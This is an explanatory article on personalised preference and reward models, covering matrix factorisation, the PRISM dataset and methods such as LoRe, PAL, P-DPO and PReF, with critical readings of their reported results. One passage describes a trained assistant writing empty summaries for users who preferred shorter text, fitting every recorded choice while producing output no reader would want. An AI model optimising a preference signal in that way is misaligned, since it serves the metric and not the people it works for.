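# Preference models conditioned on a person's history, and what they learn about individual values

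## What does a person's history add to what the item already tells us?

A preference model predicts which of several options a person will choose, or how highly the person will rate them. The options can be films, songs, news articles or an AI assistant's replies. Some preference models take only the options as input and therefore make the same prediction for everybody. Others also take in a user history, a record of what one person chose, rated or wrote before, so they can make different predictions for two people who face the same options.

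Film services and online shops have long used such histories to decide what to show each customer. Developers of AI assistants now use them too, hoping to tailor replies to each user.

A person's history adds less when the item alone already predicts their response. Most people prefer a well-made film to a badly made one, and most people who ask a factual question want the correct answer, so a model can predict those reactions without a history. A history can help only when a person's response differs from the usual one and their earlier choices help predict that difference.

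### Ratings and recommender systems

The idea comes from recommender systems, which select content for a user, often without a search query. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides them into two families. Content filtering describes each product by its attributes, such as a film's genre and cast, and matches these to a profile of the user. Collaborative filtering uses only past behaviour and looks for patterns across many users. If two people agreed about earlier films, one person's rating of a later film helps predict the other's. Collaborative filtering is generally more accurate, but it has no data on new users or products, which engineers call the cold start problem.

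A recommender can predict ratings fairly well from three averages, without knowing what kinds of films a person likes. Koren and colleagues illustrate this with a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. Suppose the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than other people. The baseline estimate of Joe's rating is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

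Matrix factorisation adds the missing part. The system gives each film a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, and gives each user a list of the same length. One number in a film's list might correspond to how serious the film is, and the matching number in a user's list to how much that user likes serious films. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products yields the adjustment for this user and this film:

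predicted rating = overall mean + item effect + user effect + (user's numbers · film's numbers)

The program learns the numbers from known ratings, so nobody has to decide in advance what they stand for. In one common procedure, it goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the error of its current prediction, and shifts the film's and the user's numbers slightly to reduce that error. It also penalizes large numbers. Without the penalty, the program could fit a user's few ratings almost perfectly and still predict the next one badly.

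The Netflix Prize was a major public test of these methods. In 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental company, released more than 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 anonymous customers. It offered $1 million to the first team whose predictions beat its own system by 10 per cent. The ratings covered only about 1 per cent of the possible combinations of customer and film. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight. Its own system had an error of 0.9514 stars, and the prize required 0.8563. Thousands of teams competed over three years to cut the typical error by less than a tenth of a star, on a scale of one to five. A team that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky won in September 2009 with an improvement of 10.06 per cent.

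Some of that improvement came from better averages. Koren and colleagues remark that item and user effects capture much of the signal in the ratings, and that the factor model should fit only what remains. Koren (2009) reports in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, his account of the final entry, that the team first improved its baseline predictors, which improved the matrix factorisation built on them. Lower prediction error therefore does not by itself show that a system has learned more about anyone's taste.

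### Preference pairs and reward models

Developers of AI assistants usually collect comparisons instead of star ratings. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example in which a participant asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer, as nearly anyone would have, since Zuma had left office years before. Choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, which is one reason the method spread.

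The pairs serve to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Engineers often build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

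P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises A's chance to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent, but no lead makes the choice certain. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices people made as likely as possible under this formula.

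Liu and colleagues describe a three-stage training process. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model to preference pairs. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty that keeps the assistant close to the model from the first stage. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the assistant directly on the pairs without building a reward model.

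This process usually combines everyone's pairs, and the formula has no term for the person who made each choice. The resulting pooled model gives a response the same score whoever is asking, even when the people behind the training data disagreed.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people's preferences differ, standard preference learning implicitly combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. If five annotators compare every pair of three replies, and three of them rank the replies A, B, C while the other two rank them B, C, A, then A collects 6 points, B collects 7 and C collects 2. The pooled model would give B the highest score, although three of the five annotators prefer A. The paper also shows that the Borda count can give annotators an incentive to misreport their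 preferences in order to pull the model their way.

A personalised reward model adds the user as an input. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write its score as r(x, y, u), where x is the prompt, y the response and u the user. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same, except that both scores are now specific to one person.

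A model trained on pooled data can still learn some differences between people, because different people write different prompts. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that such a model can pick up the preferences that usually go with a certain kind of question. If people who ask about prayer tend to like one style of answer and people who ask about tax another, the model can learn both styles without any record of who is asking. To add anything, a user's history has to improve on this pooled model, not just on an assistant that answers every prompt in the same style.

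### The part of a score that can change a choice

The terms of the recommender formula make it possible to say exactly what the history has to supply. Write a person's score for an item as

score = overall mean + person effect + item effect + person-by-item part.

The overall mean and the item effect add up to the item mean, the average score people give that item. The person effect is an individual's general tendency to score high or low. The person-by-item part is the stable response that remains. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) give the example of someone who, compared to most people, likes jazz and dislikes cilantro. A general habit of giving high marks could not explain both. In the survey data they analysed, where people answered the same questions twice, the person-by-item part accounted for about 8.5 times as much variance as the person effect. Answers also contain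 noise, the part that changes when the same person answers again. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for noise by predicting the probability of a choice rather than the choice itself.

Now let one person compare two replies. The prediction depends on the difference between that person's two scores. The overall mean appears in both scores and drops out when one subtracts them, and so does the person effect:

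score(A) − score(B) = [item effect of A − item effect of B] + [person-by-item part for A − person-by-item part for B]

The first bracket is the same for everybody, so only the second can make this person lean towards B when people on average lean towards A. Liu and colleagues state the general principle that pairs show only differences in reward, and that adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit to the data unchanged. A person effect is such a constant, so a model trained on pairs cannot learn it and does not need it.

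For example, suppose reply A has an average score of 70 and reply B an average of 64. A user called Ana has a person-by-item part of −3 for A and +7 for B. Let ten points of score correspond to one unit in the Bradley-Terry formula.

| | Reply A | Reply B | A minus B | Chance that Ana picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item means only | 70 | 64 | +6 | σ(0.6) = 65% |
| With Ana's person-by-item parts | 67 | 71 | −4 | σ(−0.4) = 40% |

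If Ana is also a harsh judge who takes 12 points off everything, her scores become 55 and 59. The gap is still −4 and the chance is still 40 per cent.

Allowing for Joe's strictness improves the forecast of his rating for *Titanic* from 4.2 stars to 3.9, and across thousands of users such corrections reduce the average error a good deal. But the correction takes the same 0.3 stars off every film, so a system with only the baseline would still rank films in the same order for Joe as for everyone else, and its recommendations to him would not change.

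People also differ in how sharply they distinguish between replies. One user spreads scores over the whole scale while another keeps them near the middle, and a single effect per person does not describe that habit. The habit widens or narrows the gap between two replies, which can move the probability of preferring one of them from 65 per cent to 80 or to 55. It never moves the probability across 50 per cent, so the same reply remains the favourite.

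Even a perfect estimate of Ana's tastes improves prediction only modestly here. A model with only the item means would predict A and be right 40 per cent of the time, while a model that also had her person-by-item parts would predict B and be right 60 per cent of the time. The remaining errors come from noise in the choice itself, which no history can remove. The improvement also depends on how close the two replies' averages are. If A had an average of 90 instead of 70, Ana's tastes would lower its chance of being chosen from 93 per cent to 83, and A would still be the right prediction. Personal information changes the predicted winner only when the gap between the averages is small or the person's departure from them is large.

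The example gave us Ana's −3 and +7, but in practice she has never seen either reply before. A model has to infer her reaction from other replies she judged earlier. For example, she may have tended to favour answers with concrete steps, which B contains. Matrix factorisation can do this for films, using the shared lists of numbers, because thousands of customers rated the same film. Those ratings are enough to estimate both the film's average and its other characteristics accurately. But often only one person will ever read a chatbot's reply, so the reward model has to estimate even its item mean from the words.

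### Three aims that look alike

So far the task has been to predict a choice. Anyone building a personalised assistant probably wants more than that, and discussions of the subject tend to conflate three aims.

*Predicting a choice* means naming the option that Ana will pick. The prediction is right if she picks that option, whatever her reason. If she always picks the reply at the top of the screen, a model that has learned this habit will predict her choices well.

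*Satisfying a preference* means giving Ana something she likes better than what she would otherwise have got. Xie and colleagues distinguish this from replicating a user's behaviour, so their survey leaves out systems that only predict or imitate users. A program that reproduced Ana's emails, including her spelling mistakes, would imitate her very well, but she might still want an assistant that spells correctly. Predicting a preference also differs from satisfying it in practice, because picking the better of two finished replies is a different task from writing a good one.

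The third aim, *serving a value*, goes further than the other two. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". It notes that entertaining content may satisfy a user's short-term needs, while more informative content may do the user more good in the long run. If Ana cares about making her own decisions, an assistant could serve that value by setting out her options and leaving the choice to her, even when she would have clicked on a reply that decided for her. Because a person's choices can conflict with their values, a high score for prediction does not establish success at the other two aims.

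To test whether a model has captured somebody's values, researchers need a way of describing values that does not depend on the choices they want to explain. Many use the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) define basic values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. The original 1992 theory has ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and concern for others conflicts with the pursuit of one's own success. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts. The 2012 version divides the same circle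 into 19 values. A common instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 40 items that each describe a person in two sentences, for instance as someone who has new ideas and likes to be creative. Respondents say how much that person resembles them, and their answers yield a profile of priorities. Almost everyone attaches some importance to most of the values, so people differ in how much weight they give each value relative to the others.

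### PRISM, a record of real individual preferences

Research on personalised assistants needs data that link many judgements to the same identifiable person, but most collections of preference pairs lack these links. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the main exception. It contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations, gathered in November and December 2023, in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models.

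Each participant first filled in a survey that asked about age, education and religion and included two open tasks. In one, participants wrote instructions for how an AI model should always behave, which Kirk and colleagues call a "constitution". In the other, they described their own values and guiding principles in life, often mentioning honesty, hard work and empathy. Participants also used sliders to rate how important qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity or agreement with their values were to them in an assistant.

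Participants then held six conversations on subjects they chose. Two could be about anything, two were meant to be about something important to them or to their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, and at each later turn the participant rated two new answers from it. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings.

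A researcher can turn these ratings into preference pairs. Four rated answers to one message make six pairs, minus any ties. The conversion discards how much better the participant found one answer than another. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are hard to compare between people, and the conversion removes each person's general severity or generosity because each pair compares two scores from the same person.

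The survey answers give a first idea of where people differ. Participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed less on whether an assistant should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and answers spread widely on both sides. In the conversations, participants also preferred different answers within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked whether God exists.

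In the American sample, even the model with the best record had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite in a field of four. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so participants' preferences overlapped a good deal. The other 55 per cent can't all be attributed to personal taste, because participants asked about different things, a model can be good on one subject and poor on another, and a single rating contains noise that only repeated ratings could reveal.

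PRISM can also be used to compare what people say they want with what they go on to reward. How important participants rated a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how important they rated it when later explaining their choice of a model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the particular conversation, the models on offer or the design of the task may explain part of the gap, so the result does not show that people misdescribe themselves. Still, a written statement of values and a record of ratings are separate sources of information about the same person, and a model given one may not be able to infer the other.

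These individual histories are short. The average participant left about 46 ratings in five or six conversations, while the average Netflix customer in the prize data had rated more than 200 films that thousands of others had also rated. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. The models date from 2023. PRISM's great advantage is that its participants are real people whom researchers can contact again. Two years later, 530 of them returned to try assistants that Kirk's team had trained on the PRISM ratings, including one fitted to each participant's own ratings.

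## How can a model learn a separate set of numbers for each person?

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that training a separate reward model for one person would take thousands of that person's choices. PRISM participants gave only a few dozen ratings each. Researchers therefore train one large component on everybody's choices and fit only a short list of numbers to each person.

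Matrix factorisation learned a separate set of numbers for each person who rated films. But it also learned each film's numbers from many ratings, and a newly written reply has no ratings. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using a neural network to compute a reply's numbers from its text.

### Shared scores and personal weights

LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling. It gives a reply several base scores instead of one and lets each user weight them differently. In the experiments, Bose and colleagues started from an existing reward model and left it unchanged. Just before its final score, that model represents a reply as 4,096 numbers. LoRe adds a small trainable layer that turns these into the base scores φ₁, φ₂ and so on. User i's score for reply y to prompt x is then

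r(x, y, i) = w₁(i)·φ₁(x, y) + w₂(i)·φ₂(x, y) + … + w_B(i)·φ_B(x, y)

All users share the base scores, but each user has their own weights w, which LoRe requires to be zero or more and to add up to one. The scores go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the shared layer and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. As with films, nobody decides in advance what the base scores stand for.

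Suppose the model gives each reply two scores, which happen to measure brevity and warmth. Reply A scores 1.0 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth, and reply B scores 0.3 and 1.0. Ben mostly wants brevity and Clara mostly wants warmth.

| | Weights (brevity, warmth) | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.44 | σ(0.40) = 60% |
| Clara | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.86 | σ(−0.50) = 38% |

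To add a new user, LoRe keeps the base scores fixed and fits only the user's weights to the few comparisons she has made. Suppose, for example, that she is equally likely to have Ben's weights or Clara's. If she picks A, the probability that she has Ben's weights rises from 50 per cent to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.38), or 61 per cent. If she picked the A-like reply in five independent comparisons of this kind, the probability would rise from 50 to 91 per cent.

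But even someone with Ben's weights would produce such a run only about 8 per cent of the time. Three choices out of five for the A-like reply would be more typical, and would leave the probability at 62 per cent, barely higher than after one choice. When replies differ only mildly, a person's weights can still be very uncertain after a few comparisons.

### Better questions and better starting points

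One remedy is to choose the comparisons carefully. If a terse, cold reply and a long, warm one differ by two points on each base score, Ben would pick the terse one 77 per cent of the time and Clara 23 per cent. A single choice between them therefore moves the probability that someone is like Ben rather than Clara from 50 per cent to 77 or 23, whereas two choices of A in a row would only have raised it to 72.

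Shenfeld and colleagues automate this in PReF, which uses the same weighted sum but allows negative weights. After each answer, PReF re-estimates the user's weights and finds the combination of them that is estimated with the least certainty. It then generates two replies that differ strongly on that combination and has the user choose between them. With the base scores fixed, estimating the weights is ordinary logistic regression, so the result does not depend on the starting point. In their tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

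Learning the base scores is less stable, because training has to find two sets of numbers that are multiplied together. PReF starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. It gets its first estimates from a singular value decomposition, which approximates a large table as the product of smaller ones. Training then improves the estimates and penalizes large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the decomposition or the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

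The table has to contain several people's judgements of the same pair of replies, but in PRISM each participant received different replies. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the participants, which produced 50 judgements per prompt. Their "PRISM" results are thus about simulated judgements.

Another remedy is to start a newcomer's weights in a good place. With little data the weights will not move far, so their initial values matter. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) use meta-learning, which trains a model on the task of adapting. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also scores replies by a weighted sum of shared base scores. It splits each training user's comparisons into two parts and repeats two steps:

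1. Start from common weights w₀ and adjust them to the first part of the user's comparisons: w(i) = w₀ − a·∇L(i). Here L(i) measures how badly the weights predict the user's choices, ∇L(i) is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and a is the step size.
2. Test the adjusted weights on the second part. Change w₀ and the base scores so that the same adjustment would have predicted those choices better.

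If the common weights for brevity and warmth are both 0.5, the model predicts a 49 per cent chance that a newcomer will pick reply A over B. If she picks A, one step with step size a = 0.5 moves her weights to about 0.68 for brevity and 0.30 for warmth, which raises the predicted chance to 56 per cent. A newcomer needs only one or a few such steps.

Meta Reward Modeling also gives extra influence to users whose choices it still predicts badly after the adjustment. The second step multiplies each user's error by a factor that rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as the error passes a threshold. This should stop training from neglecting people with unusual tastes. But inconsistent choices can also cause a high error, and the size of the error does not distinguish them from unusual tastes.

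### Preferred points and inferred codes

If a base score measures brevity directly, a weighted sum implies that a user with a positive weight on that score always prefers a shorter reply. Many people want a reply to be short, but not as short as possible. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can represent this by giving each user a preferred point.

PAL's first version places replies and users in the same space. The user likes a reply better the closer it lies to the user's own point, which is a mixture of K prototype points that everyone shares:

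point(i) = w₁(i)·p₁ + … + w_K(i)·p_K

score = −(distance between f(x, y) and f(point(i)))²

The mapping f is also shared, and it determines which replies count as similar. In the second version, what the user wants depends on the prompt, so the same weights can favour a brief answer to a factual question and a fuller one to a request for advice. Bose and colleagues observe that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

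For a new user, PAL fits only the K weights. These are again zero or more and add up to one, so every user lies between the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot represent a new user whose tastes lie outside that region.

Poddar and colleagues proposed variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. Bose and colleagues describe it as two networks that all users share. An encoder takes in a user's comparisons and returns a list of numbers, called a code, so VPL doesn't fit any weights to a new user. A reward network takes in this code and a reply and returns a score. Adding random noise to the codes during training makes the reward network give sensible scores across the whole range of possible codes, including ones that no training user had.

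Adding a user is quick because the encoder turns the first few comparisons into a code without further training. But VPL seems to make poor use of additional answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests on simulated users, VPL scored 78 per cent after five answers, 80 after ten and 80 after twenty, while PReF rose from 77 to 85. They describe these figures as ranking accuracy in the text but as win rates in the table, so the trend is more informative than the levels. Bose and colleagues likewise found that VPL's codes hardly changed as the number of examples increased.

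### Personal numbers inside the assistant

All these methods return a score, and the assistant still has to write something that scores well. Developers can have it write several replies and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores to steer it as it writes. They can instead train the assistant itself on each user's choices. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with P-DPO, a personalised form of direct preference optimisation.

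A language model converts each word or word fragment of a prompt into a list of numbers. P-DPO puts extra lists in front of the prompt, and these make up the user embedding. Li and colleagues try two ways of building it:

- The embedding is e₀ + o(i), where e₀ is common to all users and o(i) is user i's own offset.
- The embedding is a weighted mixture of K shared embeddings, and only the weights are personal. This is the same idea as in LoRe and PAL.

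Training changes the user embeddings and the language model together. Direct preference optimisation derives a reply's score from the assistant's own probabilities:

s(y, u) = β · log[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x, u) is the probability that the assistant writes reply y to prompt x for user u, π₀ is the corresponding probability before this training, and β is a constant. A reply has a positive score if training has made it more likely. When user u prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss that training tries to reduce is

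−α · log σ(s(y₁, u) − s(y₂, u)) − (1 − α) · log σ(s(y₁, 0) − s(y₂, 0))

The first term uses the person's own embedding. The second treats the same choice as if it came from an unknown user, number 0, who has only the common embedding e₀. The setting α controls how much weight each term gets, and Li and colleagues weighted them equally in their first two experiments.

The second term matters because a new user starts with e₀. Until the developers train on that person's choices, the assistant behaves much like a pooled one, although the user can describe in writing what they want. LoRe and PAL can adapt to a new user from a few comparisons, but P-DPO, as Li and colleagues tested it, does not.

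In one experiment, Li and colleagues took comparisons of Reddit post summaries from the TL;DR dataset and replaced the real choices of ten annotators so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained assistant, built on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, wrote longer summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. They count the empty replies as a success, because an empty reply best satisfies a preference for shorter text. The training data contained no empty replies. The experiment shows that the embeddings can separate users with opposite preferences, but also that a model can fit every recorded choice and still produce something no reader would want.

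### When can the data reveal the numbers?

Chen and colleagues provide some theory on how many comparisons each person must make. Let D be the length of the list that represents a reply, K the number of prototypes, N the number of users and m the number of comparisons per user. For a simplified PAL in which the mapping f is linear, the extra prediction error compared with the best possible model of this kind shrinks at least as fast as

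√[(D² + K·D + K·N) / (N·m)]

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The D² term is the cost of learning the shared mapping, and the users divide it among themselves. Once there are about D² users, the expression reduces to roughly √(K/m). Each person then has to make a number of comparisons proportional to K, which may be two or five, whereas an earlier analysis without prototypes had required a number proportional to D.

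For a newcomer, the bound has two parts, √[(D² + D·K²)/N] and √(K/m). More answers from the newcomer reduce only the second part, because the first depends on how many people the developers had already learned from.

These results assume that users are mixtures of K prototypes and that the compared items are random points on a sphere, which real replies are not. They also require a very large number of users. For the 4,096-number representation in LoRe's experiments, D² is about 17 million, while PRISM has 1,500 participants. The theorems give sufficient conditions, so a real system that starts from a good language model may need far fewer people, but they don't guarantee success on a dataset of PRISM's size.

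Many users are not enough if they are all alike. If everyone had Ben's weights, their choices could reveal only one quantity for each pair of replies, 0.8 times the difference in brevity plus 0.2 times the difference in warmth. For replies A and B that quantity is 0.40, which many combinations of brevity and warmth would produce. Clara's choices add a second equation, in which 0.2 times the difference in brevity plus 0.8 times the difference in warmth equals −0.50. If the weights are known, the only solution to both equations is that A scores 0.7 higher than B on brevity and 0.8 lower on warmth.

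Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this intuition into a theorem about regret, the reward a user loses when the system recommends the reply it ranks first instead of the one the user would like best. Kang's condition is that users' weights vary in every direction of the shared features that could change someone's best reply. If the condition holds, a simple system that keeps refitting its model and favouring high-scoring replies has a total regret that stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the worst-case total for any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. It is enough for the users' weights together to span all the feature dimensions, which is easier to check.

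Kang also analyses learning from a fixed dataset, where the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. Each tenfold cut in expected regret therefore takes the same number of additional comparisons.

The assumptions are strong. The set of users is finite, and every user supplies data. Their rewards are exact weighted sums of features that the model class can represent, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule or its extension to more than two options. Each user's best reply also beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. For the fixed dataset, the compared replies must come from the assistant's starting version.

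It is unclear whether the diversity condition can fail when all of this holds. If users give a feature no weight, a mistake about that feature barely changes their rewards, so the fixed margin keeps the same reply in first place. The result for fixed datasets lists only the general assumptions, not diversity. The intuition about Ben and Clara is sound, especially for newcomers who differ from all earlier users, but the claim that diversity is strictly necessary looks weaker than the paper's title suggests.

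Kang tested the theory only in simulation. The main run had ten simulated users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per user. Regret did level off early, but the run offers little guidance about a person who has made ten choices.

Even perfect predictions would not show what the personal numbers mean. If the example used the sum and difference of brevity and warmth as its base scores, Ben's weights would become (0.5, 0.3) and Clara's (0.5, −0.3), but the overall scores would stay the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data determine the users' rewards but not the individual base scores, unless the method restricts the weights. So a weight of 0.8 on a base score does not by itself show that a person cares about brevity.

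Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. For Ben and Clara, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives reply A 0.60 and reply B 0.65. Ben's deviation adds 0.24 to A and subtracts 0.21 from B, while Clara's does the reverse. The average and the deviation correspond to the item mean and the person-by-item part, and relabeling the base scores doesn't change either.

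### What the authors report

The largest reported gains come from simulated users. The table gives reward-model accuracy first for users in the training data, then for new users. The pooled baseline is a single reward model for LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling, and ordinary direct preference optimisation for PAL.

| Method | Whose choices | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Simulated users, each a mixture of ten reward models | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
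| PAL | Simulated preferences for long or short summaries | 58.9% / 55.4% | 92.8% / 91.6% |
| LoRe | 40 real annotators of TL;DR summaries | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| LoRe | PRISM participants | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 40 real annotators of TL;DR summaries | 68.1% / 68.2% | 69.0% / 69.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM participants | 64.3% / 64.2% | 64.8% / 64.9% |

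The simulated users match the assumptions of the methods tested on them. In LoRe's simulations, each user's preferences are a weighted sum of existing reward models, which is the form LoRe fits. PAL had two prototypes and was tested on two groups with opposite tastes. On the same summaries, P-DPO reached 91 per cent for known users but only 55 per cent for new ones, as expected, since new users get the common embedding.

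PAL also did well on a dataset of real people's choices between AI-generated images, but even a version with one prototype, which treats everyone alike, beat the previous best model there. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to annotators made the choices in such datasets too uniform.

A programming error undermines LoRe's gain of seven to ten points on PRISM, which otherwise looks like the best evidence from real people. Eldagla and colleagues report that the published code stored the preferred reply as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred reply from the punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. They say the LoRe team confirmed in correspondence that the error affected the published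 accuracies. The error would also help explain why LoRe did equally well on known and new PRISM users with fewer than four examples each, since the punctuation was the same for everyone.

Cai and colleagues report smaller gains. Their main result on PRISM is 65.3 per cent, against 64.4 for the pooled model, but they used a newer underlying reward model than most of the competing methods did. With the older one, the gain is about half a point, similar to the variation between random splits of the data. When they ran the earlier methods VPL, PAL and LoRe on PRISM, none beat the pooled model. Gains on the TL;DR summaries were about one point, perhaps because each annotator supplied 100 or 150 comparisons for training.

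Such small gains could mean that the methods miss real differences between people. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial users with known, conflicting tastes. A single shared model predicted 52 per cent of their choices correctly, while personal weights predicted 91 per cent, so the method can find strong differences. On two datasets of real preferences, including PRISM, personal deviations brought no reliable gain. The method may still have missed weaker or more complicated differences.

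Li and colleagues used AI models to judge P-DPO's replies. For six artificial user profiles, GPT-4 rated P-DPO's replies above those of ordinary direct preference optimisation in 91 per cent of cases on average. For PRISM, they trained Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o judge the replies while playing 20 of the participants; no participant judged them. P-DPO won 62 to 66 per cent of 76 comparisons against a model that had the participants' written profiles but not their individual embeddings. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good models could each score above 50 per cent.

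Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 real volunteers, who each chose between two replies to 30 prompts. PReF used each volunteer's first 15 choices to set that person's weights. In the other 15, volunteers preferred the reply adapted to them over GPT-4o's standard reply 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). The base scores came entirely from simulated users, so they carried over to real ones at least in part. But the study didn't compare these replies with ones adapted to another volunteer or to the volunteers' average taste. If most volunteers liked shorter or friendlier answers than GPT-4o gives by default, a single set of weights for everyone might have won nearly as often.

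## Can a history be used by putting it, or a summary of it, in the prompt?

A language model takes text as its input, so developers can use a person's history without fitting any personal numbers. They write the history into the prompt and leave the model's weights alone, which is known as in-context conditioning. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet Pilot*, write the resulting input as

X ‖ φ(X, D)

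Here X is the user's new question, D is the stored history, and ‖ means that one text follows the other. The function φ selects or condenses the history, and it can do this in several ways:

- It can copy in raw past comparisons, each with its question, the reply the user chose and the reply they rejected.
- It can retrieve only the records that resemble the new question. If Ana asks for a recipe, the prompt includes her earlier questions about cooking but not those about tax.
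- It can supply a summary that a language model wrote earlier, such as "prefers short answers with concrete steps".

Some commercial assistants also carry information from one chat into the next. ChatGPT's memory at first held short notes about a user, and in April 2025 OpenAI extended it to past chats.

Du and colleagues warn that a long history contains stale, contradictory or irrelevant records, while a summary may leave out unusual or recent preferences. A summary can also be wrong. *RLPF* (2024) describes training a summariser to help another model predict a user's next activity. Before this training, the summariser sometimes mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that were not in the user's history, and it still occasionally invented details afterwards.

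Summaries can still help. LinkedIn's engineers trained a summariser on several sources of data about each user. According to *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adding the summaries to a retrieval system raised Recall@10, the share of relevant items that appear in the first ten results, by 3 per cent.

### Training a summariser on its usefulness

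Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a good summary is one that helps a reward model predict the user's choices. Their method, PLUS, trains the summariser and the reward model together by repeating four steps:

1. The summariser takes in a user's past conversations and writes a summary z.
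2. The reward model scores two new replies in the light of z, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability for the user's actual choice.
3. The summariser receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward. A probability of 0.8 earns −0.22 and a coin toss earns −0.69, so reinforcement learning makes the more helpful summaries more likely.
4. The reward model trains on the same choices, using the new summaries.

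Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on artificial users built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI replies with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In one version each user cares about either helpfulness or honesty, and in a harder version users differ over four qualities. They also trained on 1,000 participants from PRISM and predicted each one's choices in a conversation held out from training. The table gives the accuracy of a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters.

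| What the reward model receives | UltraFeedback, two qualities | UltraFeedback, four qualities | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Raw past conversations | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% | 61.3% |
| PLUS summary | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| The user's true or self-reported preferences | 69.1% | 70.6% | 62.6% |

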